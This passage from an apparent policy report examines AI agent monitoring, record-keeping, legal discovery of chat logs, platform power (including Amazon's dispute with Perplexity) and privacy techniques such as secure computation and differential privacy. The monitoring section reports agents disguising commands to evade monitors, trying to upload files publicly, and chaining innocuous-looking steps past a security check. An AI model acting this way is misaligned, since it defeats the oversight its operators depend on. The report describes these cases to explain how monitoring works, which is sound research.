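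Tool providers have a different kind of leverage. A bank, for example, could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a deployer it trusts. Customers who prefer to run their own agents would then feel pressure to switch to approved ones and accept whatever logging came with them. An agent might get around the rule by using the bank's website the way a person does, and the bank might respond by demanding proof of identity for risky transactions, even from customers who have never used an agent. Chan and colleagues raised this as a possibility in 2024. They hope people will be able to prove they are human without revealing who they are.

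The company that hosts a model can read the requests of everyone whose agents use it. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the user also asked for help editing status reports on other covert operations. From this evidence, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. Few people would object to exposing such an operation, but a provider could learn as much about a newspaper or an opposition party from one employee who shared similar details with its model.

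Decentralization can increase the number of watchers. An agent that runs on a rented server, uses a hosted model and deals with ten websites leaves records with up to twelve companies. Most would see only a small part of what the agent did, though the model's host could see nearly all of it. Each company that wants to catch harmful agents has a reason to check everyone's, because it can't tell in advance which ones are trying to avoid detection. Running both the model and the agent on a personal computer removes the server provider and the model's host from the list. An employer may still find an agent on a work computer, which is what Microsoft's search for OpenClaw is meant to make possible.

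### Who can obtain the records

Records that a company keeps for safety or convenience can become evidence. *What You Tell Your AI Could End Up In Court* (Arshad, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a federal court in New York ordered Bradley Heppner, who was facing securities fraud charges, to hand over notes about his legal defense that he had drafted with Claude. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. Experts warned that these histories reveal people's thoughts and intentions with unusual clarity. An agent's log would also show what the person then had the agent do.

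A lawsuit can also expose the conversations of people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times and other news organizations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and asked for a large sample of ChatGPT logs. OpenAI offered to search for conversations involving the plaintiffs instead. In January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein upheld earlier orders to produce all 20 million logs in the sample and rejected OpenAI's argument that this would invade users' privacy, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

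The court considered privacy, and National Law Review lists three safeguards: a reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use the material. Removing names helps less when a conversation describes an unusual illness or a dispute in a small town. The protection was also uneven, because the evidence came from ordinary users, who had the least bargaining power. The sample was drawn from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) notes that it excluded business and education customers and developers who use OpenAI's programming interface.

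Police and other agencies can ask for records directly. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Content requests cover what users and models wrote, while non-content requests cover other account data. The table shows how many requests OpenAI received in three half-year periods.

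| Period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest figures in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* are about eleven times those for late 2024. They are still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users, and user growth presumably explains some of the increase. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests from agencies, but only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic received far fewer requests in the same six months, 20 for non-content data and two for content. It urges agencies to go to the customer first where possible.

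Private parties in civil cases can also serve requests for user data. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where legally possible and appropriate. A user who receives notice can try to object in court, but someone who appears only in another person's conversation would probably never hear about the request.

Most of OpenAI's reports about users begin with its own monitoring rather than a government request, and that monitoring evidently finds serious abuse. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. That is about 160 times the number of government requests it received.

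The more detailed a company's logs are, the more an intruder can steal. Chan and colleagues warn that cloud providers with poor security could expose what they learn from monitoring. Moltbook's open database exposed private messages and access tokens. A stolen token can be worse than a stolen log because it may let the thief act as the agent.

### The case for monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents shows how useful these records can be. Earlier in 2026, the company said it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 and received everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. It sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes. It caught agents disguising commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real-world sabotage or scheming.

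OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for very long periods, that kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have given up. Tests before its internal release had missed this behavior. Staff noticed it because they were monitoring a limited release, and they paused access. They turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions over long jobs, and built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. In replays of some earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

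OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring the company had by October: probes of the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI is assessing its own work, and METR found gaps in the system as it stood in July. Even so, monitoring caught failures that earlier testing had missed, and this is a strong argument for watching powerful agents closely.

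The monitoring also intruded fairly little on privacy, because these agents did company work for company staff, although the records show what each employee asked for. Monitoring a personal assistant this closely might improve its safety just as much, but would intrude far more on its user's privacy.

### Testing the proposed limits

Monitoring doesn't require storing data. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring without storage to a messaging app that deletes abusive messages as they arrive without keeping anyone's chat history. Keeping no records is the strongest protection against later misuse, because courts and thieves can't obtain records that don't exist. In practice, "no logging" may still mean brief storage, as with Google's version, which kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote.

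Longer jobs make this limit harder to keep. OpenAI found that its model could get past a security check through a series of steps that each looked acceptable, so its newer monitor reviews the whole sequence. A job can last days or weeks, and the monitor needs the earlier steps for at least that long. OpenAI also needed recorded failures to build and test its safeguards. Users need records too, so that they have something to show a reviewer if they think a filter wrongly blocked their agent.

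One compromise is to delete the record when a job ends unless the monitor has flagged something. An agency may still ask a company to keep data it would otherwise delete. Anthropic received seven such preservation requests, covering 29 accounts, in the second half of 2025. Deletion also doesn't limit what a filter searches for, so a filter that stores no messages can still alert a manager whenever a message mentions a union.

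If somebody must keep the records, the next option is to restrict access to them. Chan and colleagues would give each party only the records and detail it needs for a legitimate purpose. A government that wants to know how widely hospitals use agents could receive totals. An investigator who needs records about a particular person would have to show a compelling reason, get approval from an independent third party, or both.

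Totals can still expose individuals in small groups. A manager might learn that a team's agents opened the company's counseling page three times in a month, and that the total drops to zero when one team member is excluded. The manager then knows whose agent opened the page. Adding random noise can hide such differences, but it makes the totals less accurate.

When people must justify a request to see agent records, the protection this offers depends on who judges the request. In the New York Times case, independent judges weighed privacy against the plaintiffs' needs and still approved the disclosure of 20 million conversations over OpenAI's objection. An employer that searches its own agents' logs may not have to persuade anyone outside the company. Chan and colleagues suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide who may use the records. This could give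 employees a say, but only if the employer gave up its unrestricted access.

Collecting less information about low-risk agents would protect the most people. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing information about business uses over personal ones, and about tools that could do great harm, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. American financial regulators similarly collect identifying information about traders whose transactions exceed a threshold.

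The EU's AI Act also ties record-keeping to risk by requiring high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Suppliers of these systems and the organizations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can obtain suppliers' logs with a reasoned request. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and software meant to monitor and evaluate workers. An employer that used AI to judge employees from their agents' logs could therefore come under these rules, while an ordinary inbox assistant probably wouldn't.

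These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Agents in medicine, law and finance can do some of the worst damage and also hold some of the most private information, so monitoring the riskiest agents most closely can expose that information. Keeping only part of each record would help. A log for an agent that pays bills could include the amount, recipient and approval of each payment, and leave out the conversation in which its user explained why money was short. The list of recipients might still reveal private matters if it included a clinic or a divorce lawyer.

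## Who gains power from running the coordination system

A company that runs a system through which agents deal with each other gets their records, and it may also be able to admit or exclude agents, rank them, set prices and defaults, learn from everyone's activity, and switch agents off. Defaults matter because many users never change them. If an assistant books flights with one travel company unless its user asks for another, that company will probably get most of the bookings.

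An orchestrator adds little to its owner's power if that owner also owns all the workers, so the orchestrator in the table is a general assistant that calls on other companies' agents and tools. A protocol steward is an organization that maintains a shared standard, as the Agentic AI Foundation does for A2A.

| Power | Orchestrator's operator | Market operator | Protocol steward |
|---|---|---|---|
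| Admit and exclude | Chooses which outside services the assistant may call | Chooses who may buy and sell | Can't keep out agents that follow an open standard |
| Rank | Chooses who gets each task | Orders listings and search results | None, unless it also runs a directory |
| Set prices and defaults | Sets default suppliers and may charge them a fee | Sets fees, auction rules and minimum prices | Sets technical defaults |
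| Learn from activity | Sees requests, tool calls and which results users accept | Sees searches, bids and sales | Sees almost none of it |
| Switch off | Stops its own agents and stops calling others | Suspends accounts and pauses trading | None |

A steward has power because it decides what the standard includes. A2A currently has no mandatory field for the identity of the person making a request. If its steward added one, every company that adopted the new version would have to collect that information. In a peer network, the companies that provide directories, hosting and models hold most of the other powers.

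### Why AI may move control to the center

Hayek argued that planners can't gather the local knowledge they need. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, argues that powerful AI weakens this objection by turning local knowledge into data that can be sent elsewhere and by letting one decision-maker process much more of it.

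The model compares two ways of owning a business. In one example, either the headquarters of a café chain owns two cafés or each café's manager owns one. The headquarters and the two managers all put in effort that no contract can fully specify, such as learning what the neighborhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which gives each party what it adds to the business, averaged over every order in which the three could have joined. Ownership affects effort because people work harder when they expect to keep more of the result.

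The outcome depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could produce without headquarters.

In one-sixth of the joining orders, a manager joins when only headquarters is there. In half of them, the manager joins before headquarters and has to work alone. In the remaining third, the manager joins last, and ownership makes no difference. If headquarters owns the cafés, the first case is worth λ/6 to the manager and the second is worth nothing, because a manager without a café can't produce anything. If managers own the cafés, the two cases are worth 1/6 and α/2. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when

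λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If managers could produce 20% of the value alone, coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

Hayek's objection reverses the result. If only the manager knows what to bake, the ovens are useless to headquarters without the manager. Owning them then gives headquarters no extra reason to invest and weakens the manager's incentive, so local ownership is better. But if headquarters can learn from sales data what the neighborhood likes, central ownership is better again.

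Headquarters also has to be able to process the data. With N cafés, of which it can handle K at once, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With 100 cafés and α still at 20%, a headquarters that can handle only ten cafés needs λ above 12, which is hardly plausible. One that can handle all 100 cafés needs λ just above 1.2.

AI agents could strengthen both effects, because what users tell them about their budgets, preferences and reasons becomes text that a company's models can process.

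Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Much of their evidence comes from retailing. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. Other researchers have found that companies that invest heavily in information technology grow larger.

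Nearly all of this evidence concerns older technology, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. Factors other than computers may also have contributed. For instance, private equity firms bought and combined many small businesses during part of the same period.

AI could also help people outside headquarters. If a chain's expertise becomes data, a café can use a copy and may no longer need the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this, but still expect centralization to prevail where local decisions strongly affect each other. They expect local control to survive where situations are rare, where a decision can't wait for a distant reply, or where the law requires a person to decide.

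Central ownership may leave some people worse off even where it is more productive. A manager who owns nothing has less to fall back on in a negotiation, so the business can earn more while the manager gets less of it.

### Does concentration slow discovery?

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks centralization has a larger drawback. Central control can be good at improving known methods, but he argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that breakthroughs come from many people trying different things.

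Frey uses Japan as an example. By 1980 its autoworkers were 17% more productive than American ones, and about two-thirds of Japanese research and development went into improving processes. Japan stalled when the most important innovation moved to software. In the United States, antitrust policy opened markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated, and newcomers helped build the internet economy. Frey also contrasts Silicon Valley with Zelenograd, a centrally controlled Soviet technology center. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of concentration, since the Soviet Union differed from California in many other ways.

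OpenAI's Navier–Stokes fleet explored opposite answers under one owner, which is strong evidence that discovery doesn't need many owners. A single owner can evidently pay for extensive exploration. But that owner also chooses the problems, and it has little reason to fund an experiment that could destroy its main business.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say that local decisions may work better in periods of innovation and uncertainty, so the two arguments conflict less than they seem. An operator could run routine work more efficiently and still hold back new ideas. For example, if a marketplace ranks agents by their past records, an agent with a new method starts near the bottom and may never get enough work to show that its method is better.

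### Agents that serve a platform

An operator may also use its position against its own users. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) uses the term "platform agent" for an agent that a company such as Google, Amazon or Meta controls and designs to serve the company's interests. The term also covers agents from companies that hope to become platforms, such as OpenAI and xAI.

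They expect platform agents to make surveillance more harmful. Today's advertising systems rely on statistics about huge numbers of people, and most people ignore most ads. An agent that handles someone's email, shopping and travel could learn that person's particular worries and habits, and use them to influence what the person decides.

The same knowledge makes it harder for users to leave. A user who switches after several years with one assistant gets worse service until the new one has learned as much about them. A platform can make switching harder still by designing its services to work best with its own agents. Users who delegate also have fewer chances to notice bad treatment. Someone who has an agent find a hotel may see only the booking, without the alternatives they would have seen while searching themselves.

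Kapoor and colleagues add that platforms could use agents to control what people do online. The training and filters that stop an agent from helping with a crime can also stop it from doing other things the company dislikes.

As an alternative, Kapoor and colleagues propose an "agent advocate", which acts only for its user, as a lawyer acts for a client. It could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. To make such agents practical, they want broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. They also want open standards for safety and interoperability, and regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors. Advocates would still need matchmaking services to find sellers, but they could watch those services for unfair treatment and switch between them more easily than people can.

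The paper mostly predicts harms rather than measuring them. Its proposal also has a funding problem. A platform can give its agent away and earn commissions from sellers, but somebody has to pay for an advocate's computing. If users pay, people with little money may be the most likely to choose the platform's agent.

### What open protocols leave to the orchestrator

Open standards may do less to limit platforms than Kapoor and colleagues hope. *Going Headless* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) examines companies that sell specialized AI products for fields such as law and accounting. Some investors and founders think these companies should "go headless" by giving up their own interface and letting general assistants call their expertise as a service.

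Suppose a tax-software company offers its service to AI assistants through an open protocol such as MCP, and most customers now reach it through one assistant. The protocol lets the assistant call the service, but the assistant's owner still decides whether it will. The owner can build its own tax feature and stop calling the service, or keep the service available but call a competitor first. Even without copying any software, the owner can learn which tax questions are common, where the service fails and which answers users accept, then use this to build a replacement. It doesn't need a contract with the tax company to do any of this.

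Contracts can limit some of this copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't train on business customers' data by default. But an orchestrator can still see which tools people use, and outsiders can't easily check what its owner does with that information. Platforms can also end a program entirely. OpenAI worked with the software company Wolfram on a ChatGPT plugin in 2023, but later withdrew all plugins.

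Hydari and Muzaffar advise specialized companies to keep control of whatever makes their work accountable, such as a licensed accountant's approval, the evidence behind a figure and the official record. An assistant can imitate a calculation much more easily than it can take professional responsibility for the result. They also advise against depending on a single orchestrator. Open protocols let the tax company connect to a second assistant without rebuilding its product, but this helps only if its customers are willing to use that assistant.

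Customers can become dependent too. If a company moves its approval rules out of tested software and into an assistant's instructions, it takes on what Hydari and Muzaffar call "rule debt", the future burden of maintaining those rules and answering for them. They argue from economic theory and a few examples, so they explain how an orchestrator could use its position but not how often this happens.

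### Amazon and Perplexity

A platform may also refuse to let outside agents in. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose optional Assistant agent can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had broken an earlier agreement to keep its agents out of the store unless the two companies agreed on terms. Amazon also accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome, and it sued in November.

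Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and said the Assistant would make shopping worse. According to FindLaw, Perplexity argued that Amazon was mainly worried about customers seeing fewer ads, which Amazon disputes. Amazon could have both concerns, since an identifier helps a store investigate fraud and makes it easier to exclude a competitor.

In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its Assistant out of Amazon accounts. The court reasoned that Perplexity had permission from the customers but not from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused the order before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

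On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. Comet runs on the customer's machine. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the page, while the customer's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges decided that the customer accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

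The court also said that a ban would "impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). But the court limited its decision to the facts of the case, as Retail Insight Network notes. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts Amazon from there.

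Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continued in the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling lifted the ban on Perplexity's agent but doesn't require Amazon to admit agents. Amazon can still set terms of use and try to block agents that break them.

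Amazon had already used this power against another company. On the evening of September 20, it began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

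*Amazon opens its seller tools to outside AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon opened some of its tools for independent sellers to Anthropic's Claude three days after it began blocking Muse. Amazon's new plugin for sellers launched first with the company's own assistant, Quick, and in a test version with Claude, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026). These decisions were consistent, since helping a seller manage inventory is different from shopping for a customer, but in both cases Amazon was deciding which outside agents could use its platform and what they could do.

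Neither company offers an agent advocate. If Amazon won, it would gain more control over which agents its customers can use, whereas Perplexity's servers could keep receiving screenshots of what those customers look at if Perplexity won.

### Governments and dispersed groups

Economic power can also become political power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that large companies can afford more lobbying, and that companies whose AI selects and summarizes information can influence public debate. They also suggest that if AI makes some skills less valuable, people may gradually invest less in education, which research links to civic participation and stable democracy. They leave open how large this last effect would be.

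A government gains the most when nearly all agents pass through one system, because it then needs only one operator's cooperation. Suppose people use their agents to book buses and print signs for a protest. The government could demand the organizers' names from the operator or order it to suspend their agents. It could also have the operator rank the protest's website so low that few agents find it, which the organizers might never notice. If the organizers used ten operators in several countries, the government would need help from many more companies, some beyond its legal reach.

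An operator that depends on the government for business is less likely to refuse its requests. Frey describes how China steers licenses, credit and contracts toward politically reliable conglomerates. The same central control could help police stop a large fraud within minutes, so it matters a great deal whether the government needs a court's approval to use it and whether the people affected can appeal.

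Agents might also help people who have little power individually. The agents of 300 tenants with the same landlord could compare rents and repair records, find tenants with similar problems and draft a joint complaint. Organizing this by hand takes time that many tenants don't have.

The landlord can use agents too, and can probably afford more of them. A wealthy group could have thousands of agents pose as ordinary citizens, much as a small number of people controlled Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts. Officials might respond by requiring proof of identity, which would expose genuine tenants who fear eviction. And if the tenants' agents all use one company's model, that company can refuse to help them. There is little evidence yet on whether agents will help dispersed groups more than already powerful ones.

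### Holding operators to account

A single operator is at least easy to identify. Perplexity knew who was trying to exclude it, and Amazon had to defend its position before judges. In a dispersed system, there may be nobody to hold responsible for harm such as tacit collusion, and when agents all depend on one model, it can be hard to see who has power.

This is a good argument for having an identifiable operator, but not for giving one operator every power. The Texas case about Google's ad exchange still hasn't reached a jury, and advertisers would have had trouble detecting the alleged practice from their own bids. Knowing who runs a system doesn't help much if nobody outside can inspect it or make its operator change.

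Lawmakers could split the powers among several organizations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list structural separation, which bars a company from combining certain businesses, among the rules that could limit centralization. In an agent marketplace, one organization could verify identities, another could rank sellers and a third could hear appeals from excluded agents. If none of them could sell in the market, the one that ranked sellers would have no products of its own to favor. The one that verified identities wouldn't need to know what anyone bought.

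Splitting the powers makes emergencies harder to handle, because the organization that detects a fraud may have to ask another one to stop it. The market operator could keep the power to suspend an agent for 24 hours, and an independent body would have to approve any extension. The separation would also have to cover ownership and hosting, since one cloud company that could read all the organizations' data would undo much of it.

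Another option is to leave the operator intact and give it legal duties to its users. The deployer of a personal agent could owe the user a duty of loyalty, which would rule out secret commissions from sellers. A marketplace can't be loyal to both sides of a sale, but the law could require it to publish how it ranks sellers, apply the same rules to its own products and give reasons when it excludes an agent.

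These duties would be hard to enforce because users rarely see the offers their agents rejected and, as in Project Deal, may not notice a worse result. An auditor could test an operator by submitting pairs of requests that differ only in the commission a seller pays, then checking whether the ranking changes. Some of the requests would have to come from ordinary users' accounts, since an operator that recognized the auditor's requests could treat only those fairly.

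## Coordinating without exposing private data

Laws can limit what an operator does with agents' records, while several techniques limit what the operator receives. With these techniques, a marketplace can set a price without seeing the bids, or a cloud company can run an agent without being able to read its messages. Users still have to trust somebody, such as a chip maker or the company that issues the keys.

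### Adding numbers that nobody sees

Secure multi-party computation uses cryptography to let several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Suppose three agents need 5, 8 and 3 hours on a shared machine, and the machine's owner needs to know only the total. The arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits of a sum count. Each agent splits its demand into three parts by picking two at random and choosing the third so that all three add up to the demand. It then sends one part to each of three servers.

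| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 41 | 77 | 87 | 5 |
| Agent B | 12 | 90 | 6 | 8 |
| Agent C | 55 | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| Server's total | 8 | 97 | 11 | 16 |

A's parts, for example, add up to 205, and the last two digits give 5. Each server adds the parts it received and announces the last two digits of the sum. The three announcements, 8, 97 and 11, add up to 116. The last two digits are 16, so the agents need 16 hours in all.

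Server 1 received 41, 12 and 55, and later the total. It can't infer anything about A's demand from the 41, because the two missing parts could bring the sum to any number from 0 to 99. Even if servers 1 and 2 collude, they can't work out A's demand without the 87. All three servers would have to collude to recover the individual demands. But if one server fails before announcing its total, the result is lost.

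The total itself reveals some private information. A can subtract its own 5 and learn that B and C need 11 hours between them. If A and B share their numbers, they can work out that C needs 3. Cryptography can't prevent this as long as the agents learn the exact total.

This simple version also relies on everyone following the rules. If server 1 announces 9 instead of 8, the total becomes 17 and nobody notices. More elaborate versions can detect such cheating, but they need more computation.

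Addition is fast because each server can work alone. To multiply or compare hidden numbers, the servers have to exchange messages, and a large language model performs billions of multiplications for every word it writes. Forough and colleagues estimate that secure multi-party computation and fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data, each take 100 to 10,000 times as much computation as working on unprotected data. At those rates, a reply that normally takes two seconds would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours.

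### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Auctions need far less computation than language models. In January 2008, Danish farmers traded sugar-beet contracts in an auction that used secure multi-party computation. Its designers believed it was the first large practical use of the technique. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, 2009) explains why the farmers needed it.

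The contracts gave farmers the right and the duty to deliver beets to Danisco, the only processor in Denmark. After the EU cut its support for sugar beets, contracts needed to move to the farmers who could grow beets most profitably. A national auction could arrange this, but a farmer's bids would reveal much about the farm's finances, and Danisco could use this when it renegotiated prices. Danisco had to be involved in the auction because it administered the contracts and some of them secured farmers' debts to it. Hiring a consultancy as a trusted auctioneer would have been very expensive.

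The solution was to have three servers act as the auctioneer. Danisco ran one, the growers' association ran another, and the research project that built the system ran the third. Each bidder stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and their computer split and encrypted these numbers before sending them to the servers.

The servers then looked for the price at which supply came closest to demand. They started with a price in the middle of the range, added up the hidden quantities supplied and demanded at that price, and compared the totals. If demand was higher, the right price had to be higher too, so they repeated the comparison at the middle of the upper half. About 12 such comparisons are enough for 4,000 prices. The result of each comparison could be public, because anyone who knows the final price can work it out.

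This system split numbers differently from the example above. If a bid is 42, the software picks a random slope, such as 5, and gives the three servers one point each on the line 42 + 5x, with values 47, 52 and 57. (The real system used modular arithmetic here too.) One point could lie on a line with any starting value, but two points determine the line and reveal the 42. Two colluding servers could therefore have read every bid. Bogetoft and colleagues accepted this because none of the three organizations seriously suspected the others of an attack. The organizations also didn't want the responsibility of holding the bids.

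A total of 1,229 farmers took part, and about 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports about 2,400 bids. The three servers were ordinary laptops. In a survey of bidders, 78% agreed that keeping their bids confidential was important.

The designers considered removing the names and letting one party read the anonymous bids. They decided against it because the bids would still have shown how much farmers were willing to trade at every other price, which is valuable to a company with no competitors. The plan would also have failed the test for contextual privacy, because it would have revealed more than the auctioneer needed to determine the outcome.

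AI agents could use the same method, since a bid is already a list of numbers. The method suits some auctions better than others. In the Danish design, the number of comparisons depends only on the number of possible prices, but in a second-price auction it grows with the number of bidders. A market that clears once a season can also tolerate delays that would be a problem for agents trading every second.

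### Differential privacy and its budget

The exact total of 16 hours let A and B work out what C needed. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to a result before anyone sees it. It guarantees that, for every possible result,

probability with a person's data ≤ e^ε × probability without it

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. One person can change a count of people by at most 1, so for a count it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. This distribution is symmetrical around zero, and the average size of the noise equals the scale.

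Suppose the agents of 12 employees opened their company's counseling page this month, and a manager may see the count with noise added at ε = 0.5. The noise has a scale of 2, so the published figure will be off by 2 on average, and within 5 of the true count 92% of the time. Since e^0.5 is about 1.65, no result can change the odds that a particular employee is among the 12 by more than that factor. A manager who had put the chance at 50% could raise that estimate to 62% at most, even if they knew everything about everyone else. The count has to be of people rather than visits, because if one employee could account for three visits, the noise would have to be three times as large.

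Repeated questions weaken the guarantee because their ε values add up. If the manager gets 20 fresh answers to the same question, the combined ε is 10, and a bound of e^10, or about 22,000, offers almost no protection. Averaging the answers reduces the typical error from 2 to about 0.5, and rounding the average gives exactly 12 more often than not.

A system therefore needs a privacy budget, which is a limit on the total ε. With a budget of 1, it can answer two questions at ε = 0.5, or ten at ε = 0.1, each with an average error of 10. After that it can't answer new questions, but it can safely repeat answers it has already given.

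Whoever adds the noise usually sees the exact count. A group of servers could avoid this by adding noise to a hidden total before revealing it. Each agent could instead add noise to its own report, so that nobody has to trust a central party. But if 1,000 agents each did this with ε = 0.5, the total would typically be off by about 70, instead of the 2 expected if noise were added only once.

Large technology companies and the U.S. Census Bureau already use differential privacy, according to NIST, the American standards agency. A vendor's promise of privacy can still be hard to judge, so NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

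### Protected areas inside processors

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor designed to prevent even the machine's owner from reading its contents. The hardware encrypts the area's memory, so a cloud company's administrators should see only scrambled data. The area can hold one small part of a program or a whole virtual machine with an agent inside. Some Nvidia graphics processors extend the protection to large models running on them.

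Users also need to know which program is running inside. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs it with a key that the chip maker vouches for. The user's software checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one, and sends data only if both checks pass. This process is called remote attestation.

The main advantage of this approach is that it works with ordinary language models at nearly full speed. Forough and colleagues cite benchmarks in which protected graphics processors handled 4% to 8% less work than unprotected ones.

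Bogetoft and colleagues argued in 2009 that secure hardware is fundamentally different from secure multi-party computation, because one machine still holds all the data in readable form and somebody has to install, update and back up that machine. Attestation partly addresses this problem by letting users check a hash of the program to detect changes. But the hash is reassuring only if somebody trustworthy has examined the program.

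Users also have to trust the chip maker to design the protection properly and keep its keys safe. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke these protections. Some attacks needed physical access to the machine, while others, such as the one in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), used only software. Chip makers don't promise to stop the physical attacks. *TEE.fail* (2025) reports that Intel treats them as out of scope, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) reports that AMD does too and plans no fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that these attacks are harder in a closely guarded data center. That helps against outsiders, but the guards work for the cloud company, which the hardware is supposed to keep out.

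### When protected agents exchange information

Two protected agents can check each other's attestations and encrypt their messages so that neither host can read them. Verification is harder in longer chains, where a user may check an orchestrator, which checks a specialist agent, which checks a tool. Forough and colleagues find that no current hardware lets the user verify the whole chain, and that neither A2A nor MCP has attestation built in.

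Shared memory is a weak point too. Of the seven systems that Forough and colleagues compare in detail, only CAEC, a research system for newer Arm processors, fully protects the confidentiality of agents' memory. It lets agents that have verified each other share a protected region of memory, which takes up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than passing encrypted data through ordinary memory. AMD's design can't share protected memory this way without hardware changes because each virtual machine has its own encryption key.

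None of the seven systems fully ensures that messages and stored data are current. A dishonest host can restart an agent from an old copy of its memory, and the agent may not detect it. If that agent was tracking a privacy budget, it would lose its record of how much it had already used.

The host can also see the time, size and destination of each message an agent sends, which may reveal what the agent is doing even though the content is hidden.

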